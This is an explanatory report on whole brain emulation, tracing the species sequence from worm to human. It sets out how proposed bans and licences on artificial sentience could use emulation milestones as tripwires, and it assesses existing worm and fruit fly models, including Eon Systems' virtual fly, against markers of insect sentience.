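# Mammalian brain emulation milestones as tripwires for rules against artificial sentience

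## How brains are to be emulated, one species after another

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain into software. Researchers map an animal's neurons and the synapses that join them, measure how the neurons behave, and build a computer model that runs the same processes. Much of the field eventually aims to emulate a human brain, after first emulating the smaller brains of a roundworm, a fruit fly, a young zebrafish, a mouse and a monkey. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide pursue brain emulation directly.

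Animals can suffer, and a good enough copy of an animal's brain might suffer too. Some philosophers and scientists have therefore proposed bans, pauses or licences for research that could create artificial beings with feelings. Any such rule must specify when it starts to apply, and the sequence of species to be emulated provides several obvious thresholds.

### Emulation and simulation

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Sandberg and Bostrom took the term from computer science in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulation matches a system's outputs, as a simulation does, but it also implements the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail.

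Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A large language model trained on one person's diary learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write new entries in the same voice. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a model can fit every page without resembling that brain internally.

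Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction mathematically. A system has an internal state x, which a rule f updates at each time step in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule g turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own update rule F simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two models can therefore behave alike when only one is an emulation, and an inspector who sees only their behaviour could not tell which.

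Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might equally well have done. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a model must include at least 90% of an animal's neurons to count as "whole brain", and must reach a minimum of biological detail to count as an emulation.

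According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a team could emulate a brain without understanding how its parts produce intelligence or consciousness. The team would need a full list of the parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. The roadmap therefore separates a brain emulation from a "mind emulation", one that has experiences, and examines success criteria only for brain emulation. A team could meet every engineering target in the roadmap and still not know whether its emulation had experiences.

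### Three capabilities

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running a model with a body.

Researchers record neurons' activity in the living animal. In calcium imaging, they give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when the cell is active, and watch through a microscope. The method covers up to about a million cells in the mouse cortex, but it is too slow to catch many of the individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Researchers can also make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then use light to switch them on or off, a method called optogenetics. In a perturbation test, they do this in the animal, do the equivalent in the model and compare the results. This gives evidence about causes, whereas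 passive recording gives only correlations. Modellers use some recordings to set a model's parameters and others, held back for the purpose, to check the result.

Technicians map a brain after the animal has died. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Electron microscopy shows which neuron connects to which but very little about the chemistry of the synapses, which partly determines their strength. Newer methods that swell the tissue and label its proteins may reveal that chemistry.

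The brain model is a large set of equations. The simplest spiking version of a neuron, the point neuron, sums its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed versions divide the cell into compartments and track the flow of ions through its membrane. In the embodiment step, researchers connect the brain model to a simulated or robotic body, which supplies sensory input and moves according to the model's output, so that they can compare its behaviour with the animal's.

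Small models already have enough computing power. Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, notes in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as a worm needs. The worm still lacks a convincing emulation because nobody has enough measurements to set the parameters correctly.

### Why small animals come first

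In the 2008 roadmap, researchers first build an automated pipeline that turns a piece of brain tissue into a running model, then apply it to larger and larger brains. A worm with a fixed set of neurons would show that the pipeline can handle a complete organism, although Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that researchers might skip this step. A snail or an insect would show whether emulation produces appropriate behaviour; if researchers had trained the animal before scanning it, they could check whether the copy remembered the training. Mice or rats would show that the method works on mammalian anatomy. A larger mammal would show how well individuality, memory and skills survive the copying, and would let researchers study safety before anyone copied a human.

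The sequence also tests the assumption on which the whole project depends, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that there is a level between the atom and the whole brain below which a modeller can ignore the details without changing what the larger parts do. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible, and researchers would spend less money finding that out with a snail than with a monkey.

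Zanichelli and colleagues give a further reason, the limits of microscopes. Light scatters in brain tissue, so cell-by-cell imaging in a living mouse reaches only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres down. They see no foreseeable way of recording every neuron in a mammal at once. Structure can be mapped at any depth, because a laboratory can slice and image dead tissue for years. For a mouse or a human, then, researchers can hope for a complete map of structure but only scattered samples of activity. The plan is to learn how structure determines activity in the worm, the fly and the fish, where it is realistic to measure both, and to apply this to mammalian connectomes. Work on the small animals would therefore supply part of the method for mammals, as well as being a trial run.

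Funding is another reason to start with small animals. A comprehensive mouse programme would cost roughly $100 million to $1 billion, and Zanichelli and colleagues think funders will want to see validated emulations of small animals first. They also expect that success in the mouse would probably lead to massive investment in human emulation. A rule that stopped work before the mouse would therefore prevent the result most likely to attract funding for the remaining work.

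The two plans list slightly different animals. The roadmap does not include fish, and the 2025 report has no monkey chapter, though it mentions marmosets and rhesus macaques among the relevant species it left out. Together, the plans give six stages, with two candidate species for the monkey stage.

| Stage | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300, spread through the body | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
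| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Monkey: marmoset | about 630 million | about 7.5 cm³ |
| Monkey: rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | about 85 cm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 cm³ |

The monkey figures are based on cell counts that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published in 2007, which BioNumbers catalogues in *Comparative cellular composition of the brain of the tree shrew*. The monkey volumes are converted from brain weight. The other figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

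The fly has more neurons than the larval zebrafish, in a brain half the size. But the zebrafish is a vertebrate, its brain is closer in structure to a mammal's, and it will have about 10 million neurons as an adult. Ranking the stages by neuron count therefore gives a different order from ranking them by kinship to humans, and whoever writes a rule has to choose between the two.

The steps are uneven. The neuron count rises about 500-fold from the fly to the mouse, with no stage in between, and then roughly tenfold at each later step. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain and finds that rodent brains follow a different scaling rule. By that measure, a monkey brain is a better guide to the human brain than a mouse brain is.

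### Sentience and tripwires

For these rules, sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It does not require language or the ability to reflect. Because nobody can measure it directly, the philosopher Jonathan Birch offers two categories for cases of doubt in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024).

A *sentience candidate* is a system for which the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the system, and it must be rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions. The second condition excludes systems that people merely suspect are sentient, without knowing what might harm or help them. An *investigation priority* does not meet both conditions, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and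 human activity already affects it in ways that would call for precautions if it were one. Birch counts octopuses as candidates and spiders as investigation priorities, though neither label means that the animal is sentient.

A *tripwire* is a condition fixed in advance that triggers a ban, a pause or a licence requirement once it is met. For example, a rule could require a licence to run an emulation of a vertebrate brain, or start a moratorium (a temporary ban) when any model passes a million neurons. Birch's categories can also serve as tripwires, if a rule takes effect once a type of emulation becomes a sentience candidate.

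Whether any emulation could be sentient is disputed. Functionalists hold that experience depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that what matters is the computation it performs, so running the right program is enough. In their best-known argument, a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave as before, and it seems strange that experience should fade while nothing else changed. If they are right, a sufficiently accurate emulation of a mouse would feel what a mouse feels.

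In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doubts that silicon could match a neuron exactly. Some spikes seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so its signalling is hard to separate from what keeps it alive. Simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and simulating a brain produces experiences only if computation is enough for experience. Seth would call even a perfect emulation a simulation if it ran on an ordinary digital computer.

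Birch argues for precaution without first settling who is right. He starts from a minimal duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. He defines suffering as gratuitous when the activity that causes it is indefensible or the precautions are less than proportionate. He considers it reckless to put a sentience candidate at risk without asking which precautions would be proportionate. His opening example is Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 and lay unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious and explained nothing to her. When she could communicate again, through a keyboard, she described how frightening and painful the suctioning of her airway had been.

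This reasoning will not persuade someone who is certain that software cannot feel, since that person sees no realistic possibility of sentience in any emulation. But Seth grants that his case may be entirely wrong, and he warns that conscious machines, if they came, could suffer in ways that people would fail to recognise. He and a functionalist could therefore disagree widely about the odds of sentience and still both see grounds for care. Birch warns more specifically that an emulated animal could be sentient without showing impressive intelligence, so precautions should depend on the markers of sentience rather than on how clever the system appears.

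## Proposed bans and licences for creating artificial sentience

Most people who have proposed rules on artificial sentience were thinking more about AI than about brain emulation. But a rule worded broadly enough to cover a sentient chatbot may also cover an emulated fly.

### Metzinger's moratorium

The strictest proposal comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*. He calls for a global ban, lasting until 2050, on any research that sets out to create "synthetic phenomenology" or that "indirectly and knowingly" risks creating it. The term means conscious experience on artificial hardware, so the ban would apply even to experiences that felt neither good nor bad. The argument runs as follows:

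1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Artificial consciousness could increase it dramatically and irrevocably. Metzinger calls this a "suffering explosion", and he regards the evolution of complex nervous systems as an earlier one.
3. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no good theory of suffering that applies to all hardware.
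4. It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size.
5. Research that aims at artificial consciousness, or knowingly risks it, should therefore stop until 2050.

Some of these premises fit emulation better than others. A single emulated fly would not amount to an explosion, but emulations can be copied, and Birch fears an explosion if people experiment on emulated animals without limit. There are also fewer open questions about an emulation than about a chatbot. If a mouse can suffer, the main open question about a faithful copy of its brain is whether computation is enough for experience.

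A more basic disagreement is over what could justify the risk. Metzinger accepts that very good reasons can justify some risk of suffering, but he makes no such exception for an incalculable risk. Someone who expects emulated mice to spare living ones would want the exception to cover incalculable risks too. Metzinger also puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. A utilitarian who expects artificial beings to enjoy their lives could reject that priority, as the forum post *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* acknowledges. The post still favours delay, arguing that a government can lift a ban later but will find it much harder to reverse the creation of a new class of sentient beings.

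Metzinger's proposed ban would run until 2050, but governments could refine it, extend it or repeal it early in light of research on artificial suffering, which he wants to continue during the ban. He admits that this research may itself produce the first artificial suffering.

Metzinger proposes four preliminary conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own. Some of those states must feel bad. And it must be unable to recognise them as mere representations, since otherwise it could distance itself from them. If engineers could block any of the last three, they could build a conscious machine that never suffered. People who emulate brains have much less freedom to do this, because they aim to copy the animal's organisation as it is. Metzinger traces the sense of ownership to a model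 of one's own body, located in space and time. On that view, connecting a brain model to a body could be morally important.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) says the argument is unsound because it makes a category error common in discussions of AI. It describes the feared outcome as an explosion of "human-like" suffering. Metzinger's worry is broader, because he thinks machine suffering could be very different from ours and that people might fail to detect it.

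### Who "knowingly" takes the risk?

Few emulation projects directly aim to create experience. The 2008 roadmap set success criteria for copying brains but not minds, so a team that followed it would fall under Metzinger's proposed ban only if it knowingly risked creating experience.

Birch objects to that qualification. Knowing something requires believing it, and he suspects that the vast majority of AI researchers do not believe they are risking artificial sentience. Yet people can be reckless without knowing it, just as a drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is driving safely.

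The objection applies with some force to emulation. Suppose two laboratories run identical emulations of a mouse. One director is a functionalist who thinks the emulation may well feel pain, and the other is certain that software feels nothing. Read literally, the ban would stop only the functionalist, although any suffering would be the same in both laboratories. It would also give directors a reason not to investigate whether emulations can feel pain.

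Deleting "knowingly" creates a different problem, because someone must then decide which research is in fact too risky. Courts can do this for driving because people understand what makes driving dangerous. Birch doubts that anyone understands sentience well enough to do the same for AI.

As one solution, Birch considers limiting the ban to work with a clear pathway to a sentience candidate. The ban would then cover neuron-by-neuron emulation of the nervous system of any animal that is a sentience candidate, the artificial evolution of virtual nervous systems, and attempts to build a minimal version of whatever a computational theory of consciousness requires. Birch concedes that this is an odd scope for a rule about AI. It would leave out large language models, which started most of the public debate, and include very simple systems that their designers consider far from sentient. If legislators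 added language models, the ban would cover almost the whole AI industry.

The scope of a ban is unusually clear for emulation, however. Birch counts adult insects and all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, but nematode worms only as investigation priorities. A ban limited to sentience candidates would permit worm emulations and first apply to emulations of the adult fly. The larval zebrafish is a harder case, because Birch wants more research on vertebrates in their juvenile and larval stages.

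### Licences that run ahead of the technology

Birch thinks a moratorium deserves discussion and is probably the safest way to remove the risk. But he calls a precaution proportionate only if no measure that does less harm would reduce the risk enough, and a ban would sacrifice scientific knowledge and possible replacements for animal experiments. He leans towards letting the research continue under a licence.

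His *run-ahead principle*, however, holds that regulation should always go further than current technology warrants and take account of the risks on credible future paths. The principle would therefore allow a rule on mouse emulation even though nobody has yet emulated a mouse. It does not specify how strict the rule should be.

Birch's licensing scheme would apply to companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, and to companies whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. For emulation, it would presumably have to include universities and research institutes as well. To obtain a licence, an applicant would sign up to a code of good practice and, if no suitable code existed, help to pay for one. Birch tentatively suggests four requirements for the code:

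- a written rationale explaining how the potential benefits may balance the risks;
- a review of that rationale by an independent panel;
- immediate publication of any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals;
- openness about what work is under way, and about how many artificial sentience candidates it produces and of what type.

He takes British regulation of animal experiments as a model. In Britain, researchers may not work on sentient animals entirely in secret, but the panel members who review a project must keep what they learn confidential. The last requirement would raise the question, which animal laboratories never face, of whether a copy paused and restarted counts once or twice.

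Licensing has a practical advantage over a ban. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* points out that if creating a sentient being were illegal, researchers who suspected they had created one would have a reason to hide it and might avoid helping it. The post also warns that an unevenly enforced ban would hold back the most scrupulous laboratories and leave the work to less scrupulous ones.

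Birch admits that licensing does not solve the problem of scope. He thinks a broad scope does less harm when the rule requires only compliance with a code. Metzinger would impose the ban first and work out the codes afterwards. Birch would put both options to citizens' assemblies.

### Testing and equal protection

Birch quotes a 2020 proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider that is less radical than Metzinger's. Developers of sophisticated, general-purpose AI would test their systems for consciousness as a normal part of research. Any system that was conscious, or that people had some reason to think conscious even without a definitive test, would receive the same legal protections as other sentient beings.

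On a narrow reading, the testing requirement would not cover an emulated fly, which is neither general-purpose nor sophisticated by the standards of AI. The rule about uncertain cases matters more for emulation, but Birch finds a gap in it. Many legal systems protect sentient animals badly, so equal treatment can mean equally poor protection. Where the law does not protect laboratory rats, the rule would not require protection for an AI either, and the same reasoning would apply to an emulated rat. Birch wants adequate protection for both biological and artificial candidates for sentience, which would first require better laws.

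He also doubts that a definitive test will ever exist. Evidence about animals has never taken that form; researchers combine many inconclusive signs.

### Proposals and laws of 2025 and 2026

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) explicitly apply their argument to whole brain emulations. They argue that if an AI system has a non-negligible chance of having moral interests, aligning it (making its goals fit human values) could easily involve deceiving, hurting or wrongfully destroying it. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until someone resolves these issues, but they set no date. Much of the argument doesn't apply to an emulated fly or mouse, which isn't capable enough to need aligning, but the objection to inflicting suffering would still apply.

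The main example is a story set in 2080. Governments have banned AI models above a certain level, but a company emulates flies, mice, rhesus monkeys and finally a human without breaking the ban, because the benchmarks were written for a different technology. A real statute could plausibly have the same gap.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) recommends that developers adopt "qualiaphobic" neural networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This recommendation would suit emulation even less. A companion essay, *Introducing* (Hoel, 2026), sets the goal that no current or future theory of consciousness could predict that such a machine is conscious. A good brain emulation would fail that standard, because any functionalist theory that attributes consciousness to the animal would also attribute it to the copy. However, Hoel and Aguirre are writing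 about AI products, so a legislator would have to decide whether to extend the idea to research models.

American state legislatures have instead considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. A Kentucky legislator was introducing another in September 2026, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

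Some bills would also settle by law whether AI systems are sentient. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare them non-sentient for all purposes of state law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) quotes similar wording from an Ohio bill. The article examined measures in nine states and found that none had an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review.

None of the four laws in force limits what anyone may build. A law like Missouri's could obstruct a licensing scheme. If a court decided that a brain emulation was an AI system, a state regulator would struggle to treat it as something that might suffer.

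No known law in force restricts brain emulation, but the counts of legislation cover only American states, so one may exist elsewhere. The public might accept such a law. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* cites a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, though the question did not mention copies of animal brains.

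### Four kinds of trigger

To turn any of these proposals into a tripwire, a legislator has to replace "risks creating sentience" with one of four kinds of condition that an inspector can check.

The simplest tripwire is a named species. A rule could require a licence for any emulation of a mouse brain, much as animal research laws list the animals they protect. An inspector could apply the rule before work began, because a team has to choose which species to emulate. But naming a species does not specify how complete or accurate an emulation must be before the rule applies.

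A *quantity*, such as a number of neurons or synapses or an amount of computing power, is also easy to state in advance. It would cover a model that mixed data from several species or resembled no particular animal. But Birch warns against using brain size as a guide to sentience, and none of the proposals above relies on it.

*Fidelity* separates a serious emulation of a brain from a rough one. Birch's clear-pathway ban uses both fidelity and species as criteria, since it covers only neuron-by-neuron copies of sentience candidates. But researchers will probably make many bad copies before they make a good one. In Bradley and Saad's story, the human emulation spends the equivalent of about a million years in states resembling dreams or psychosis before it works properly. A rule that applied only to accurate copies would not cover the failed versions, even if they suffered.

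The remaining option is to look for markers of sentience, the behaviour or internal processes that scientists accept as evidence of sentience in animals. Birch would treat an emulated insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it showed the same pattern of behaviour that made the living animal a candidate. Markers suit a licence, which can require researchers to report them and a panel to respond. They suit a ban less well because nobody can observe them until the emulation is running, and by then it may already have suffered.

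## Worm and fruit fly models: has a line already been crossed?

Software versions of a worm's nervous system and a fly's brain already exist, and the head of one company has called its virtual fly a real uploaded animal. If any of the proposed rules were in force today, an inspector would have to start with these models.

### The worm in the Lego robot

The OpenWorm project began in 2011 to reproduce in software what each of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* does. This looked realistic because biologists had had a map of the worm's synapses since the 1980s. In 2014 the project installed an early version in a Lego robot. According to Birch, when the robot's sonar detected a nearby object, the program triggered the artificial counterparts of the worm's touch neurons. The artificial motor neurons drove electric motors instead of muscles. Nobody had programmed any particular behaviour,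 yet the robot stopped when something stimulated its "nose", moved forward or back when its front and rear touch sensors were triggered, and advanced when its food sensor was triggered.

Birch expected a proper emulation to follow soon, but none did. He blames this partly on a shortage of money, but mostly on gaps in the wiring map, which shows synapses but not how strongly one neuron influences another or how experience changes that influence. Some worm neurons also do more than add up their inputs. For example, the worm uses a single neuron to steer towards a smell. One part of that neuron's axon (the cell's output fibre) tracks the head as it sweeps from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A point neuron can't do this because it has no internal structure.

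Researchers have since built many models that link the worm's nervous system to its behaviour, at various levels of detail. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on worm and fly models, calls this work largely unsatisfying. The reviewer also warns that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be easy, so a model that crawls convincingly for a few seconds may show little about the brain, even if its makers used only biological data.

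### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has gone further. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a wiring map of an adult fly's brain into a working model in four steps:

1. They took all 127,400 neurons that people had proofread in a map called FlyWire, and counted the synapses from each neuron to every other.
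2. They classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory, using software predictions of the chemical that its synapses release.
3. They multiplied each synapse count by a constant, 0.275 millivolts, and made the result negative if the sending neuron was inhibitory. This gave the weight, w, of each connection.
4. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier research on flies. Each rests at −52 millivolts and fires on reaching −45.

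A neuron's voltage v follows the equation dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T, where V_rest is the resting voltage, g is the input the neuron has recently received and T is 20 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, g changes by w after a short delay and fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron therefore fires only if enough excitatory spikes arrive close together, and otherwise its voltage drifts back to rest.

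The constant in step 3 was the only number the team tuned. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, so the team treated its firing as a sign of feeding.

They then tested whether the wiring mattered. Sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the true connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the weights were randomly shuffled.

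In the largest test, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. Of the 95 types predicted to cause no movement, four caused it.

The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, but could not fully suppress the response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

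For grooming, the team stimulated 147 touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae. The model picked out the neurons that earlier experiments had identified as the antennal grooming circuit. It also predicted that one group of antennal neurons would not strongly activate a key cell, despite having 78 synapses onto it, while another group with 103 synapses would. Recordings from flies showed the same difference.

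The team could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct. That figure includes the light experiment, in which most cell types produced no movement, so a guess of "no movement" would usually be correct. Without that experiment, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with only one tuned parameter.

The model's simplifications probably cause some of its errors. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which may trigger feeding in a real fly by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical junctions between them, internal states and neuropeptides, which carry signals over longer distances. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever such signals matter, and cite recordings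 from worms in which activity spread in ways that were hard to predict from wiring alone.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints, in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. In each cycle, sugar or dust on the virtual body activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, and the program then reads the activity of a few output neurons. One sets walking speed, a pair sets the direction, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. The body's movement changes what it senses in the next cycle.

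The brain model outputs something like "walk" or "turn", and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, convert these into leg movements. In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from brain to body, and Eon used only a handful of them. The team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body, and concedes that such choices are somewhat arbitrary. It also added a model of the fly's visual system, but describes the resulting activity as "decorative" because it hardly affected what the simulated fly did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

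The company made a stronger claim in its publicity. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling the result "in our view, a real uploaded animal". He added that nobody knows what its experience is, "but we take the possibility seriously".

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree, could not work out what the number meant. It is probably the 91% from Shiu's paper, which is the share of correct predictions that a model without a body made about neurons and simple responses. The launch text, which the website Human Progress reposted, gave the earlier model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the light experiment, where 101 of 106 predictions were right. Neither number would measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

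Neuroscientists objected quickly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to this body in the same way might have made it walk. He could not tell whether Eon's model was any better, because the company had not published the specifics. Shiu partly agreed, and said it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

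Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the trained body hides the brain model's faults, since its controllers can turn even a noisy signal into a well-coordinated step. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. The neurons flashing beside the fly in the video belonged to the visual model, but a different model issued the commands.

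Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd hybrid. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The paper's reviewers accepted the warning but wanted better controls, such as replacing the worm's wiring with a random network. One noted that worm circuits can produce rhythms, which are useful for walking, so the result may be more meaningful than it looks.

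The sphinx differs from Eon's system, though, because it learned through the trained link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set the links from its output neurons by hand. Shiu's shuffling test also shows that the fly's own wiring matters for getting from sugar to a feeding command, so the wiring probably helps determine when Eon's fly eats. It contributes much less to the walking that makes the video so lifelike.

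### The evidence on insects and worms

Birch draws on several kinds of evidence to argue that adult insects should be treated as sentience candidates. In one experiment, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees sugar solution at heated pads. The bees accepted hotter pads when they expected sweeter solution, and they appeared to decide in advance, which suggests that they were weighing an expected reward against an expected harm.

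Bees and fruit flies also show judgement bias. Experimenters teach an animal that green, say, means a reward and blue a punishment, then show it a colour in between. If stress makes the animal less willing to take a chance on the ambiguous colour, it has a pessimistic bias. Scientists often take this bias as a sign of mood in mammals and birds.

Other evidence comes from learning and memory. Fruit flies can learn to associate a visual cue with an event that follows after a gap, and a distraction during the gap disrupts the learning. Researchers tentatively link this kind of learning to conscious perception in humans. Bees can remember which arms of a maze they have visited, and they adjust quickly when experimenters swap the rewarded and unrewarded cues.

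Andrew Barron and Colin Klein add an argument from anatomy. They think the central complex, a region of the insect brain, models the insect's moving body in space, much as the midbrain does in vertebrates. Birch uses this to extend candidacy from bees and fruit flies, which have the best behavioural evidence, to all adult insects. A larva's central complex is not fully developed, so he leaves larvae as investigation priorities.

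The older case against insect sentience rests largely on how insects respond to injury. A mammal with a crushed foot limps and tends the wound, but in 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues reported that they knew of no insect that did anything similar. Insects with crushed feet pressed them down as hard as before, and a locust went on feeding while a mantis ate it. Birch suggests that clusters of neurons in the insect's body may control its responses to injury locally, while the brain still registers other things as good or bad. One of the sceptics, the entomologist V. B. Wigglesworth, saw no sign of pain when he cut an insect's outer covering, but he was sure that the right stimulus could cause it and named high temperature as the clearest example.

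The newer evidence is also open to doubt. People can hold a cue in working memory without having consciously seen it, so working memory alone is weak evidence of sentience. Barron and Klein's argument works only if sentience depends on the general type of computation, not on the algorithm or material that carries it out. Birch accepts that another panel of experts might reasonably classify all adult insects except bees and fruit flies as investigation priorities rather than sentience candidates. Fruit flies would still be candidates, so this would not affect the fly model.

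*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review that discusses Birch's principles, argues that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves a radically lower priority. It leaves open whether to accept that conclusion or reject the principles. Its objection is to the consequences of moral concern for insects and AI, and it gives no reason to think that insects feel nothing.

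The evidence for worms is much thinner. A worm will cross a dry, potentially harmful surface to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. Liz Irvine has argued that worms meet many of the criteria that Birch and others use for pain. Birch disagrees, because hunger seems to turn down the worm's threat detector through a single inhibitory connection, so the worm need not represent or weigh anything. He doesn't rule out sentience in worms, but on current evidence he would not count even a perfect emulation of one as a sentience candidate.

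### The fly model, marker by marker

Birch's condition is that an emulation must show the behaviour that made the living animal a candidate for sentience. It concerns complete neuron-by-neuron copies moving around in a real or virtual environment. He admits that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, in which case the copy would feel nothing, but he doesn't think people should rely on that possibility.

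| Evidence in living insects | Shiu's model and Eon's virtual fly |
|---|---|
| Weighing an expected reward against an expected harm | Bitter taste suppresses feeding, but only as a direct response to a present stimulus |
| Judgement bias | Missing: needs learning and a lasting internal state |
| Learning across a gap, or after cues swap meaning | Missing: connection weights are fixed |
| Working memory and attention | No demonstration |
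| A central complex that models the moving body | Wiring present, function not demonstrated |
| Response to injury (weak evidence even in living insects) | No demonstration; grooming responds to virtual dust |

The fly model comes closest to a trade-off in taste, where Ir94e neurons can stop it from responding to weak sugar but not to strong sugar. However, both stimuli are present at once, and one simply inhibits the response to the other. Birch discounts the hungry worm's behaviour for much the same reason.

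The central complex is harder to assess. This region contains the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity has been reproduced by a similar model, as Shiu and colleagues note. Eon reports no such test in its account of the virtual fly. Even a working compass would do much less than Barron and Klein describe, because it would track direction without assigning value to anything.

The fly model therefore fails Birch's condition by a wide margin. This result is less certain than it looks in the table, because behaviour is a poor guide to a brain model with so few connections to its body. Activity elsewhere in the model could resemble a real fly's without affecting what the virtual fly does. Birch describes a related problem with large language models, whose fluent conversation is weak evidence of sentience because they learned it from human text. He recommends looking inside them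 for computations that theories link to consciousness, and the same could be done with an emulated fly. Carboncopies Foundation proposes checks of this kind to establish whether a model is a real emulation, including whether it has the fly's compass activity and changes of internal state.

Lifelike behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks, flies and uses its eyes to steer. Its controller is an artificial neural network trained to mimic recorded movements, not a copy of a fly's brain. Eon's fly cannot fly, so an inspector who judged by movement alone would wrongly treat Janelia's fly as the greater concern.

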